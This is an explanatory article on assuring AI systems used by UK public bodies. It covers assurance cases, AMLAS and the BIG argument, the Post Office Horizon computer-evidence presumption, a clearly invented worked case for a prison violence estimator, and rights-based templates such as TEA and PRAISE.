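# Assurance of AI in justice, health and public services

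## What is AI assurance, and what must it show when a public body uses AI?

AI assurance is the work of producing and reviewing evidence that an AI system has the properties its makers or users claim. It continues from the first design until the system is switched off. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject, divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against a benchmark, and communicating them to the people who must decide whether to rely on the system. Public bodies that must now make this decision include police forces that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist, probation services that score how likely someone is to reoffend, and benefits offices that pick out claims to investigate for fraud.

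An everyday decision has the same structure. Suppose a family wants to borrow a friend's car to drive from London to Edinburgh. The friend claims that the car is safe for the trip. The evidence is a ten-month-old certificate from the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test, and a garage receipt for new tyres. The argument connects this evidence to the claim: the test covers brakes, steering and lights, the car passed, it has done few miles since, and the tyres are new, so it is fit for 400 miles of motorway. Setting out the argument exposes its weak points. The MOT does not cover the condition of the engine or gearbox, and ten months is a long time for brake pads. If the family decides to tow a caravan, the claim changes and the old evidence may not support it.

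### Testing, audit, certification and regulation

The car example also shows how assurance differs from testing, audit, certification and regulation. Testing produces a measurement, such as braking force. An audit checks something against set criteria, usually after the fact, as when a mechanic reads the service book to see whether the owner followed the manufacturer's schedule. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something met a stated standard when examined. Regulation is the law that requires the certificate and penalises drivers who lack one. All of these can contribute to assurance, but a car with good brakes, a full service book and a valid certificate may still be unsuitable for the journey.

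In AI certification, standards bodies publish a standard, a certification body checks the product or organisation against it, and in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks the certification body. The UK government puts great weight on standards, writing in its guide that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". By that test, much of what is called AI assurance is still advice. The guide also describes bias auditing as underdeveloped, with most audits measuring only technical or statistical notions of fairness.

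The boundary between assurance and audit is less settled. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat audit as one large element of assurance and distinguish the two in three ways. Audits look at a system's outcomes, while assurance also looks at the process that led to them. Audits mostly happen after deployment, while assurance covers the system's whole life. Audits also tend to be punitive, while assurance is constructive and often voluntary. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" to cover all of this.

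The distinctions of scope and timing are useful for a public body. The distinction of attitude fits less well, because a police force must obey equality law, and if its system breaks that law, someone needs to be able to tell the force to stop. The reasoning about process also has a gap, because Kim and colleagues treat the link between good process and good outcomes as a widely accepted premise and say that proving it is causal would need long studies across many fields. Well-kept project records are therefore weaker evidence about a system than measurements of what it does.

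### What changes when the user is the state

The government's introduction argues for assurance largely on commercial grounds, saying that customers trust a system someone has checked and that this gives the firm selling it an advantage. All six of its worked examples are businesses, among them a bank, a waste collector and an online education platform. This argument depends on customers being able to leave. Someone whose housing benefit the council has stopped cannot claim it from another council instead, and a person on a police watchlist never chose to deal with the police. The state can also detain people or withhold the money they live on, which few companies can do.

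Mistakes are also harder to see. A shop whose recommendation software fails will notice that sales have dropped. But if a court keeps a defendant in custody partly because a tool gave a high risk score, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on release, so nobody can tell whether the score was wrong. If a claimant is wrongly refused and does not appeal, the office's statistics count the case as closed. Institutions may also keep quiet about faults they do find. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations that the courts service of England and Wales covered up a software bug that made evidence disappear or appear to be missing.

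Public bodies buy much of their AI, and the seller may regard the model's workings as a trade secret. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, acknowledges that proprietary tools can limit transparency. It suggests questions for a buyer to ask before signing a contract: what data trained the model, how accurate it is, whether it has been tested on different demographic groups, and, for large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), how often it makes things up. A buyer has the most leverage before it signs, but the answers are the supplier's own claims. A buyer that cannot inspect the model needs another way to check them, such as running its own tests on the outputs.

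### Safety commitments and rights commitments

Assurance has to support two kinds of commitment that a public body makes. A safety commitment is a promise to keep the risk of injury, illness or other physical or mental harm acceptably low. A rights commitment is a duty to respect legal rights such as equal treatment, privacy, liberty and a fair hearing.

One system can involve both. For example, a prison might use software to predict which prisoners will harm themselves. If the software misses someone, that person may die, which is a safety failure. If it flags someone wrongly, officers may invade a prisoner's privacy by watching them constantly for no reason. And if the wrong flags fall mostly on one ethnic group, the prison may be discriminating even if nobody is physically harmed. A falling rate of self-harm would be good evidence of safety, but almost no evidence about privacy or discrimination.

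In the UK the rights commitments come from several bodies of law:

- **Human rights law.** The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights. The articles most relevant to AI protect liberty, a fair trial, private life, and the enjoyment of Convention rights without discrimination.
- **Equality law.** The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination, including the indirect kind, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Its Public Sector Equality Duty also obliges public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In practice that is partly a duty to find out: a force that never asked whether its tool works as well on women as on men has a problem even if the tool turns out to be fine.
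- **Data protection law.** A public body must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The UK government calls publishing this assessment, and the equality one, good practice. It does not insist on it, so outsiders may see neither.
- **Reasons and a fair hearing.** These duties come largely from judges. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts impose one where fairness calls for it. In the *Doody* case of 1993, for example, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary owed life prisoners reasons for departing from the minimum term that the judges had recommended.

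The duty to give reasons can rule out a model before anyone tests it. The UK government accepts in its ethics framework that it can be impossible to explain fully why a deep learning system or a large language model produced a given output. It tells teams to decide how much explanation they need before they choose a technique, and warns that criminal justice and social care may need more explanation than other fields.

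Other countries impose similar duties through different laws. Canada relies on its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and the United States relies on its constitutional guarantees of due process. Australia has no national human rights act, so it relies more on discrimination and administrative law.

The legal footing also separates rights commitments from the statements of AI ethics that many public bodies publish. A person can take a breach of the Human Rights Act to court, but not a breach of an ethics principle. The law reform charity JUSTICE has built a framework for AI in the justice system on this difference. According to Solicitors Journal's *First rights-based AI framework launched for UK justice system*, the framework requires a tool to serve a core aim of the system, such as access to justice or lawful decisions, and everyone who designs, develops or deploys it to uphold human rights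 and the rule of law throughout.

### Post Office Horizon

The best-known British failure of assurance involved accounting software, not AI. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu system, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster (the self-employed person who ran the branch) responsible, and often prosecuted. Software faults caused some of those shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, by the Law Gazette's count, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

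A rule of evidence made this easier. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer-produced document in a criminal case had to show, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and a common law presumption replaced it in 2000. Courts now assume that a computer was working correctly. If the defence can show that it may not have been, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

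Few subpostmasters could get that far, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults and a defendant had little to go on beyond the branch's own paperwork. The Post Office made a claim (this branch is £20,000 short, say) and produced a printout as evidence. It did not supply the argument that a Horizon printout is a reliable guide to how much money a branch should hold, and the presumption excused the prosecution from doing so. The old section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either, because a witness who knew a system's daily running could often satisfy it, and many Post Office staff would sincerely have sworn that Horizon worked.

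The presumption is still the law in England and Wales. Ministers in successive governments resisted changing it, arguing that almost every criminal case relies on computer evidence to some extent and that a new burden would therefore cause delay. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes two of them making this argument in nearly the same words. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence, which closed that April. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures. It put text messages, photographs and, more debatably, breathalyser readouts in the excluded category.

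Members of the House of Lords then tried to speed up reform. An amendment of February 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. A softer version in March would have abolished the presumption but allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, read out parts of a letter in which the minister described stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and remarked that criminal justice there had not ground to a halt. This counts against the worry about delay, but a summary of a letter is weak evidence of how often foreign courts apply such rules. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript,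 Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how anyone could prove a fault without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. The minister preferred to act through court rules, and the transcript records that Baroness Chakrabarti, who had moved the amendment, withdrew it.

The draft court rules would do much less. On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The draft aims only to improve compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One governs business records. The other requires proof that the information people fed into a machine was accurate, whereas Horizon's faults lay in what the machine did with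 it. Progress has also been slow. The agenda places the draft in Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay, but the committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly in force since 5 October, does not change Part 20.

The presumption is even harder to justify for AI. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, argued in its response to the call for evidence that both section 69 and its replacement are out of date now that criminal justice bodies use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face recognition system that is working as designed will still sometimes pick out the wrong person, because some error is part of how it works. Presuming that the system was "operating correctly" therefore doesn't tell a court whether a particular match is right. To assess the match, the court needs to know the system's error rate in conditions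 like those of the case.

### From safety cases to AI

Some hazardous industries had by then taken the opposite approach and put the burden of proof on operators. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended requiring operators to make a safety case, a written argument with evidence that an installation is acceptably safe. Regulations of 1992 barred them from running an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The nuclear and chemical industries already worked in a similar way. During the 1990s the Ministry of Defence extended the idea to software in military equipment, and researchers at the University of York developed a notation for drawing the arguments as diagrams. The National Health Service later required safety cases for health software. York researchers published a method for machine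 learning components in 2021, and from about 2024 AI developers and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) began to sketch safety cases for the most capable general models. The broader term "assurance case" covers arguments of this form for any claim, including claims about rights. Having a safety case did not prevent the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

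An assurance case usually draws on several of the other methods in the table below. Assurance is first-party when the system's builder carries out these methods, second-party when the body that buys or uses the system does, and third-party when an independent outsider does.

| Method | Question | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, and how badly? | The builder or the buyer |
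| Impact assessment | Whom could the system harm, how badly and how likely is it? | The body that plans to use it |
| Performance test | How often is the output right, and in what conditions? | The supplier, sometimes the buyer or an independent laboratory |
| Bias audit | Do the data or the results treat some groups unfairly? | An outside auditor, with the developer's help |
| Compliance audit | Do the system and its users keep to the law and to internal policy? | An internal or outside auditor |
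| Certification | Does the product or organisation meet a published standard? | An accredited certification body |
| Assurance case, including the safety case | Does all the evidence together support the claim, in this context of use? | The builder or user writes it; an independent reviewer should challenge it |

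## How is an assurance case built?

An assurance case starts with the claim that its authors want others to accept, and works down to evidence that others can check. The car journey from London to Edinburgh is a simple example that shows every part. The top claim is that the car is acceptably safe for the trip. The context specifies that the trip is this weekend, with four passengers and no caravan, and defines "acceptably safe" as no more dangerous than a typical car of its age. The strategy is how the author breaks up the claim. Here, the author considers each part of the car whose failure could cause a crash, which gives sub-claims about the brakes, the tyres and the steering. Evidence, such as the MOT certificate, supports each sub-claim. The author also makes assumptions, for instance that the friend has mentioned every known fault.

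A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of an assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, a ten-month-old certificate may not reflect the brakes' current condition. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a mechanic's report that the brake pads have worn through.

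Engineers mostly write these parts down in one of two forms. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name, and an "argument" is the reasoning that connects a claim to whatever supports it. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the diagram notation from York, a claim is a "goal", a reasoning step is a "strategy" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. A justification is the reason for choosing a particular strategy. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes a third form, the claim tree, as a simplified version of GSN.

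The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives a six-step method for building a case from the top down. The person building the case identifies a goal, defines the basis on which it is stated, identifies a strategy, defines the basis for that strategy, elaborates it into smaller goals, and identifies solutions. The standard also describes working upwards from existing evidence. This is often the realistic route for a public body that has bought a finished product, but the body then risks arguing for whatever its documents happen to support.

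The weakest point is usually a step between claims. If a car's brakes, tyres and steering are sound, the car is probably safe, but this isn't guaranteed, because the engine could catch fire. Bloomfield and Rushby want people who write assurance cases to close such gaps wherever possible by adding a "side claim", in this case that nothing else on the car could cause a crash. The side claim then needs its own evidence, and if nobody can supply any, readers can at least see the gap.

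### AMLAS: a case for the part that learns

Machine learning makes the lower levels of the argument harder to write. An engineer can inspect the design of a brake, but a model learns its rules from data and may not have learned the requirement someone had in mind. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for assuring the machine-learning component, carried out alongside its development.

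| Stage | What the team does | What the stage must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out how the model could contribute to a hazard in the wider system | The safety requirements that fall to the model |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | The model's requirements, and the results of checking that they keep the original intent |
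| 3. Data management | Specifies and gathers relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Data requirements with a justification, three separate datasets, a log of decisions and validation results |
| 4. Model learning | Builds candidate models and selects one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that its developers have not seen | Verification results, and a log of the methods and of how the team kept the data hidden |
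| 6. Deployment | Connects the model to the real system and tries it in realistic scenarios | A log of the errors to expect, and integration test results |

Each stage also ends with a written argument that draws on its documents, and the six arguments together form the safety case for the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which works through the whole process for a car's pedestrian-braking system, lists 34 items of evidence.

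Much of the difficulty lies in Stage 2. "Identify pedestrians near the crossing" makes sense to a driver, but a developer needs something to measure. The AMLAS example translates it into a size limit: the box that the model draws around each person may be no more than 10% too large in any dimension. No later test will reveal a poor translation, because the later tests check the model against the translation.

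Problems can also go unnoticed at the data stage. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure whose developers had drawn 93.6% of their records from male patients. A requirement for balance, written before anyone collected data, would have exposed the problem. Hawkins and colleagues also insist on three datasets: one to build the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. The people who gather the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and the developers must not see that data. Otherwise they can fix the model's errors on those examples without fixing the general weakness. The higher the stakes, the more independent the verifiers need to be, ranging from separate engineers to a separate organisation.

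AMLAS covers only the model itself, and it is mainly for models that learn from labelled past examples. It takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given, so if a prison service sets the wrong requirement, a model could pass all six stages and still leave people in danger.

### The BIG argument: a case for the whole system

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's case inside a larger one. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level is an ethics argument, which weighs safety against other values such as fairness and autonomy. The next level is the safety argument for the system in its setting, including the people who use it. The level below that contains arguments about the models themselves. A single-purpose model gets an AMLAS-style case, and a general-purpose model gets an argument about its capabilities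 and the controls on them.

Their example of a satellite that detects wildfires shows how the levels connect. The system has two hazards: the emergency services may miss a real fire, or they may go to a fire that does not exist and be unavailable for a real one. For the first hazard, the system must find 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up, locate each to within 200 metres and alert the services within three hours of the fire starting. For the second, it must raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. Meeting these requirements depends partly on the neural network that reads the images. But the three-hour limit also depends on when the satellite passes and how fast the message reaches a fire station, so testing the network cannot show that the system meets it.

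Tools in public services have the same structure. A probation officer or a nurse reads a risk score on a screen and acts on it under a policy, during a busy shift. An AMLAS case on its own would leave out most of this context.

### A worked example: violence in prisons

Prison staff in England and Wales use a tool that estimates how many violent incidents each prisoner is likely to be involved in over the next year. The model uses a prisoner's age, time in custody and history of assaults in custody, according to *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, a record published by the prison and probation service (HMPPS) in April 2025. An estimate of 2 means that past prisoners of similar age and record were involved in an average of two incidents in the following year. Staff use the estimates to decide who might benefit from support and to assess new arrivals. The estimates also feed into a second tool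 that recommends a prisoner's security category, though a person makes the final decision.

HMPPS reports that the model significantly outperforms a simple assault rate in tests on historic data, but the record gives no accuracy figures. The Ministry of Justice's *Principles to Practice* (2025) says the department tried out its ethics framework on the tool. Neither document is, or was meant to be, an assurance case.

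The example below is the safety branch of a case for an imaginary tool of the same kind. It is not the ministry's own case, and all its requirements and results are invented.

The top claim is that the estimates are acceptably safe for staff in one region's prisons to use when choosing which prisoners to consider for violence-reduction support. The context is that staff see each estimate beside the prisoner's full incident history, a person makes every decision, and nobody uses the number to set a security category. "Acceptably safe" means at least as good at finding dangerous prisoners as the old method, in which staff counted past incidents by hand. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes this as a comparative argument, which infers safety from doing no worse than a baseline. That inference holds only if the old method was tolerable, so the case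 should also include reasons for thinking it was.

The strategy is to argue over the hazards one at a time.

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is too low, so staff overlook someone who goes on to attack another person | The 1,500 highest estimates include at least 70% of the prisoners later involved in two or more incidents (hand counting found 60%) | In a test on 10,000 prisoners, they included 584 of 800, or 73% |
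| The estimate is too high, so scarce support goes to the wrong person, or staff treat a calm prisoner as a threat and provoke trouble | Among those 1,500, the average estimate is no more than 10% above the average number of incidents | The average estimate was 1.7 and the average outcome 1.6, a gap of about 6% |
| The estimate is out of date, so yesterday's assault does not count | At least 99% of recorded incidents reach the estimate within 24 hours, and the screen hides any estimate more than 48 hours old | 993 of 1,000 incidents arrived in time, and the screen hid the old estimate in all 50 simulated failures |

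All three sub-claims pass, but the first only just. With 800 prisoners in the count, the margin of error around 73% runs from about 70% to 76%. The tool also missed 216 people, so the case has to assume that staff will keep acting on what they see and hear on the wing and won't treat a low estimate as an all-clear. The second result also needs care, because estimates can be right on average and wrong about individuals. Of the 1,500 prisoners with the highest estimates, 916 were not involved in two or more incidents.

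The strategy also needs a side claim that these three hazards are the only ones that matter. One of the main risks HMPPS lists for the real tool is "model misapplication", meaning use for tasks it was not designed for. In the imaginary case, the context rules out using the number for security categories, and the case would need evidence that staff comply.

The first defeater concerns people who do not stay long. HMPPS did not train its model on prisoners who spent less than 95% of the following year in custody, and its description of the test data has the same restriction. It says that it evaluated the decision to leave them out of training, but does not give the result. Suppose the imaginary team made the same choice. Its test would not show how well the model works for people on remand or serving short sentences, which undercuts the first sub-claim. A reviewer asks for a new test on 2,000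 prisoners who left within the year. Of these, 100 were involved in two or more incidents before leaving, but only 48 of those 100 had estimates in the highest 15%.

That is well short of 70%, so the undercutting defeater has turned into a rebutting one. The team responds by narrowing the top claim to sentenced prisoners with more than a year left to serve. For everyone else the screen no longer shows an estimate, and staff go back to counting by hand. (The real tool displays a warning flag where someone is new to custody. A flag is a weaker control, because the number is still there to read.)

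The second defeater is that violent incidents may be poorly recorded. HMPPS says that prisons keep high-quality records of them, but Shipley writes in the *Spectator* article *Can AI prevent prison violence?* that the data staff provide is often of very low quality. Suppose an audit compares incident records with injuries treated by prison healthcare and finds that staff recorded 95 of 100 assaults at one prison and only 60 of 100 at another. Someone who has committed five assaults would then have about five on file at the first prison but about three at the second, so the estimate at the second would be too low. The test cannot reveal this because it takes its outcomes from the same incomplete files.

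The team can withdraw the tool from the second prison until recording improves, and repeat the audit elsewhere. Some doubt will remain, because the team cannot find out about assaults that nobody reported. The official responsible for the tool has to accept that doubt openly or refuse to go ahead.

### How sure should a reader be?

The 73% in the example measures the tool, whereas confidence in a case usually means the probability that the whole argument is right.

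Bloomfield and Rushby propose a standard they call indefeasibility. Belief in the top claim is justified when the people building the case have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts may remain if someone has examined and accepted them. Meeting this standard requires a thorough search for defeaters, because people cannot address doubts they have not identified.

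They also ask how well each piece of evidence separates the claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, takes the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, P(e|c), and if it is false, P(e|not c):

(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) ÷ (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

Suppose a reviewer of the prison case thinks that a test result as good as 73% had a 0.9 chance of appearing if the first sub-claim is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. The measure is (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5. After the audit, the reviewer realises that patchy records could produce a good result for a bad tool, and raises the second figure to 0.6. The measure drops to 0.2. HMPPS reports that prison staff find the real tool's estimates helpful, but if staff would be equally likely to welcome an inaccurate tool, their praise scores zero as evidence of accuracy. In most cases,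 Bloomfield and Rushby prefer reviewers to use words like "high" and "low" rather than invented decimals. The exercise is useful because reviewers have to imagine the evidence turning up when the claim is false.

A cruder method is to count how many defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of this kind called "Baconian probability", in which a case with one of its two defeaters resolved scores 1|2. The score is easy to check, but it treats trivial and fatal doubts alike, and a team could improve it by listing objections that are easy to resolve.

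Some researchers go further and calculate one probability for the whole case. The number is meant to help whoever decides whether to switch the system on, since two reviewers can both report "adequate confidence" and still disagree widely. But the result depends heavily on things that nobody has measured. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of ten sub-claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% (0.95^10). If all ten rest on the same prison records and are either all true or all false, the chance is 95%. Neither figure allows for a hazard that is missing from the case.

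In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any technique for quantifying confidence would give practitioners trustworthy results. People who propose these techniques usually show an example in which the answer looks plausible, without running controlled experiments or checking the technique against history. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby also reject a single measurement of confidence, but they find it instructive to vary the numbers within one part of a case and see what changes. That seems a better use of the numbers, though it still doesn't tell decision-makers how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about the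 misuse of AI for cyber attacks, concluded that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds.

### Paper safety and confirmation bias

An assurance case can have all the right parts and still be worthless. The standard example comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and still "missed the key dangers", largely because the people involved took the aircraft's long service as proof of its safety. Haddon-Cave later recalled in a speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm.

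According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's own criticism, as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is narrower and concerns how people had used the method. He wanted people to treat a safety case as a way of "managing risk, not assuming safety". A prison service would make the same mistake of assuming safety if its main evidence for a tool were that staff had used it for years without a serious complaint.

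Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), thinks the task of showing that a system is safe leads to confirmation bias. People given that task will look for evidence that the system is safe and tend to overlook or explain away signs that it isn't, even when they act in good faith. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's suggestion that a regulator who reads a case may also adopt its authors' mindset, when the regulator's job is to oppose them.

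Other engineers doubt that safety cases are any worse than the alternatives. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin asked why the representatives who help to certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the bias if it is such a problem. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that submit the same material for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors treat it. These are the impressions of experienced people, who would miss a bias they all shared. Three York researchers, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reject some objections to safety cases, such as the idea that teams only write them at the end of a project, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research suggesting that a case free of the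 bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

### Do the remedies work?

The usual remedies all give somebody the job of attacking the case. Authors can record defeaters next to the claims they could undermine, and the 2021 edition of the GSN standard added notation for doing so. In the prison example, the defeater about short stays would remain in the case beside the failed test, so the next reviewer could see why the claim had been narrowed. Assurance 2.0 adds the side claims, the weighing of evidence and the "countercase", a full argument that the top claim is false. Someone writing a countercase for the prison tool would start by looking for the prisoners it had missed.

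Independent reviewers can also help, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. By then, acting on a serious objection is expensive. Appointing a reviewer is also not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. A reviewer needs time, access, the authority to stop the project and an incentive to find faults.

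There is little evidence that these methods make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who developed several of them, concede that organisations adopt safety cases on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence of their utility". Bloomfield and Rushby, who subtitled their paper a manifesto, argue for Assurance 2.0 from logic and practical experience.

The most concrete result in the BIG paper comes from a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers identified sudden changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug as a hazard. On past patient cases, their original model recommended such a change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated those patients. Guided by AMLAS, they added a penalty for sudden changes and retrained the model, and the rate fell to 8%. A hazard-led process can therefore improve a design,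 but this is one model, tested by its own developers on historical records, and a careful team might have spotted the problem without AMLAS.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that it is also unclear whether most other safety activities work and are worth the cost. Weak evidence for assurance cases is therefore a poor reason to prefer another untested method. An experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant known faults in a tool like the prison estimator, give some teams an ordinary assurance case to review and others a case with defeaters and a countercase, and count how many faults each group found.

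## How can an argument show that a system respects rights, and not only that it is safe?

The prison case so far has only a safety branch. Even if all of its evidence is sound, the tool could still overstate the risk from one ethnic group or leave prisoners with no way to correct a false record. A case about rights needs claims about matters such as fairness and explanation, and people disagree about what those words mean.

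High accuracy is not enough to show that a system respects rights. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary diagnostic tool that is right about 98 patients out of 100. If the other two are the only patients from a minority group, the tool is wrong about everyone in that group.

### From a principle to evidence

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021), both at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, proposed extending assurance cases from safety to goals such as fairness, accountability and explainability. They thought audits and similar checks tend to come too late, after a team has made the choices that matter. They also wanted affected people to help build the case, partly to prevent "ethics washing", in which an organisation selects flattering evidence to make a project look more ethical than it is.

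The institute and the University of York then built the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, free software for writing such cases. A TEA case has the same layers as a safety case. For example, the goal might be "the system is explainable", a claim about its properties might be that trained staff can explain how it works, and the evidence might be user survey results.

The property claims give the principle its meaning, so a careless choice of properties can make a case look complete when it isn't. Templates can help with this choice. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes a template for fairness in mental health technology that researchers drew up after workshops in 2022. The template divides fairness into bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact.

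Burr and colleagues tried a similar division on a research tool that uses MRI scans to measure scar tissue in the heart, which can contribute to abnormal rhythms. The goal was to show that the team had designed and developed the tool to ensure that its use and impact would be fair and equitable.

| Part of fairness | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | The tool reduces variation between operators, which limits the effect of their cognitive biases | A study found its results more reproducible than visual assessment |
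| Diversity and inclusion | Its images help patients take part in decisions | None yet |
| Diversity and inclusion | Its interface is intuitive | Clinicians helped to write the operating procedure, but nobody had run formal usability tests |
| Equitable impact | Clinicians can easily obtain and run it | The code is public, under a licence that allows free use |
| Equitable impact | It does not need expensive computers | None yet; the team was still choosing a measure |
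| Non-discrimination | It does not discriminate between groups of patients | 42% of the patients in the input data were female; the team still had to check accuracy for groups such as elderly patients |

The claim about non-discrimination matters most, but there is little evidence for it. A tool can give reproducible results and still perform consistently worse for women, and a fairly balanced dataset does not show how often the tool is wrong about each sex. Burr and colleagues call the case clearly incomplete, and doctors were not using the tool for diagnosis. They found the exercise useful for a team that had never built an assurance case, and the team can use the gaps in the table to decide what to measure next. But a full case takes a lot of work, and the Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* lists the time and organisational capacity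 it needs as its main limitation.

### Weighing benefits and harms across groups

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents a template, called PRAISE, for arguing that a system should be used. The template covers more than fairness, because fairness alone does not settle that question. Its four main principles come from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect human autonomy, and distribute the results justly. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others by giving people the information they need to check the argument.

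Porter and colleagues define a use of AI as ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The definition draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a principle is justified if no one seeking terms that others could also accept could reasonably reject it. Each affected group therefore needs a reason to accept its own share of the benefits and burdens, however large the total benefit.

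The team building the case works through six steps:

1. List the benefits to each group, how likely they are and how much they matter to that group.
2. List the risks that remain for each group after the team has controlled them as far as it can.
3. List the constraints on people's autonomy, such as manipulation, deception, a lack of informed consent, or having no way to stop the system.
4. Put the three lists together and look for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, no group that bears risk for a minimal benefit may go uncompensated, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained.
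5. Check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.
6. Bring together specialists and affected people, or their representatives, to discuss what remains. They compare their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise.

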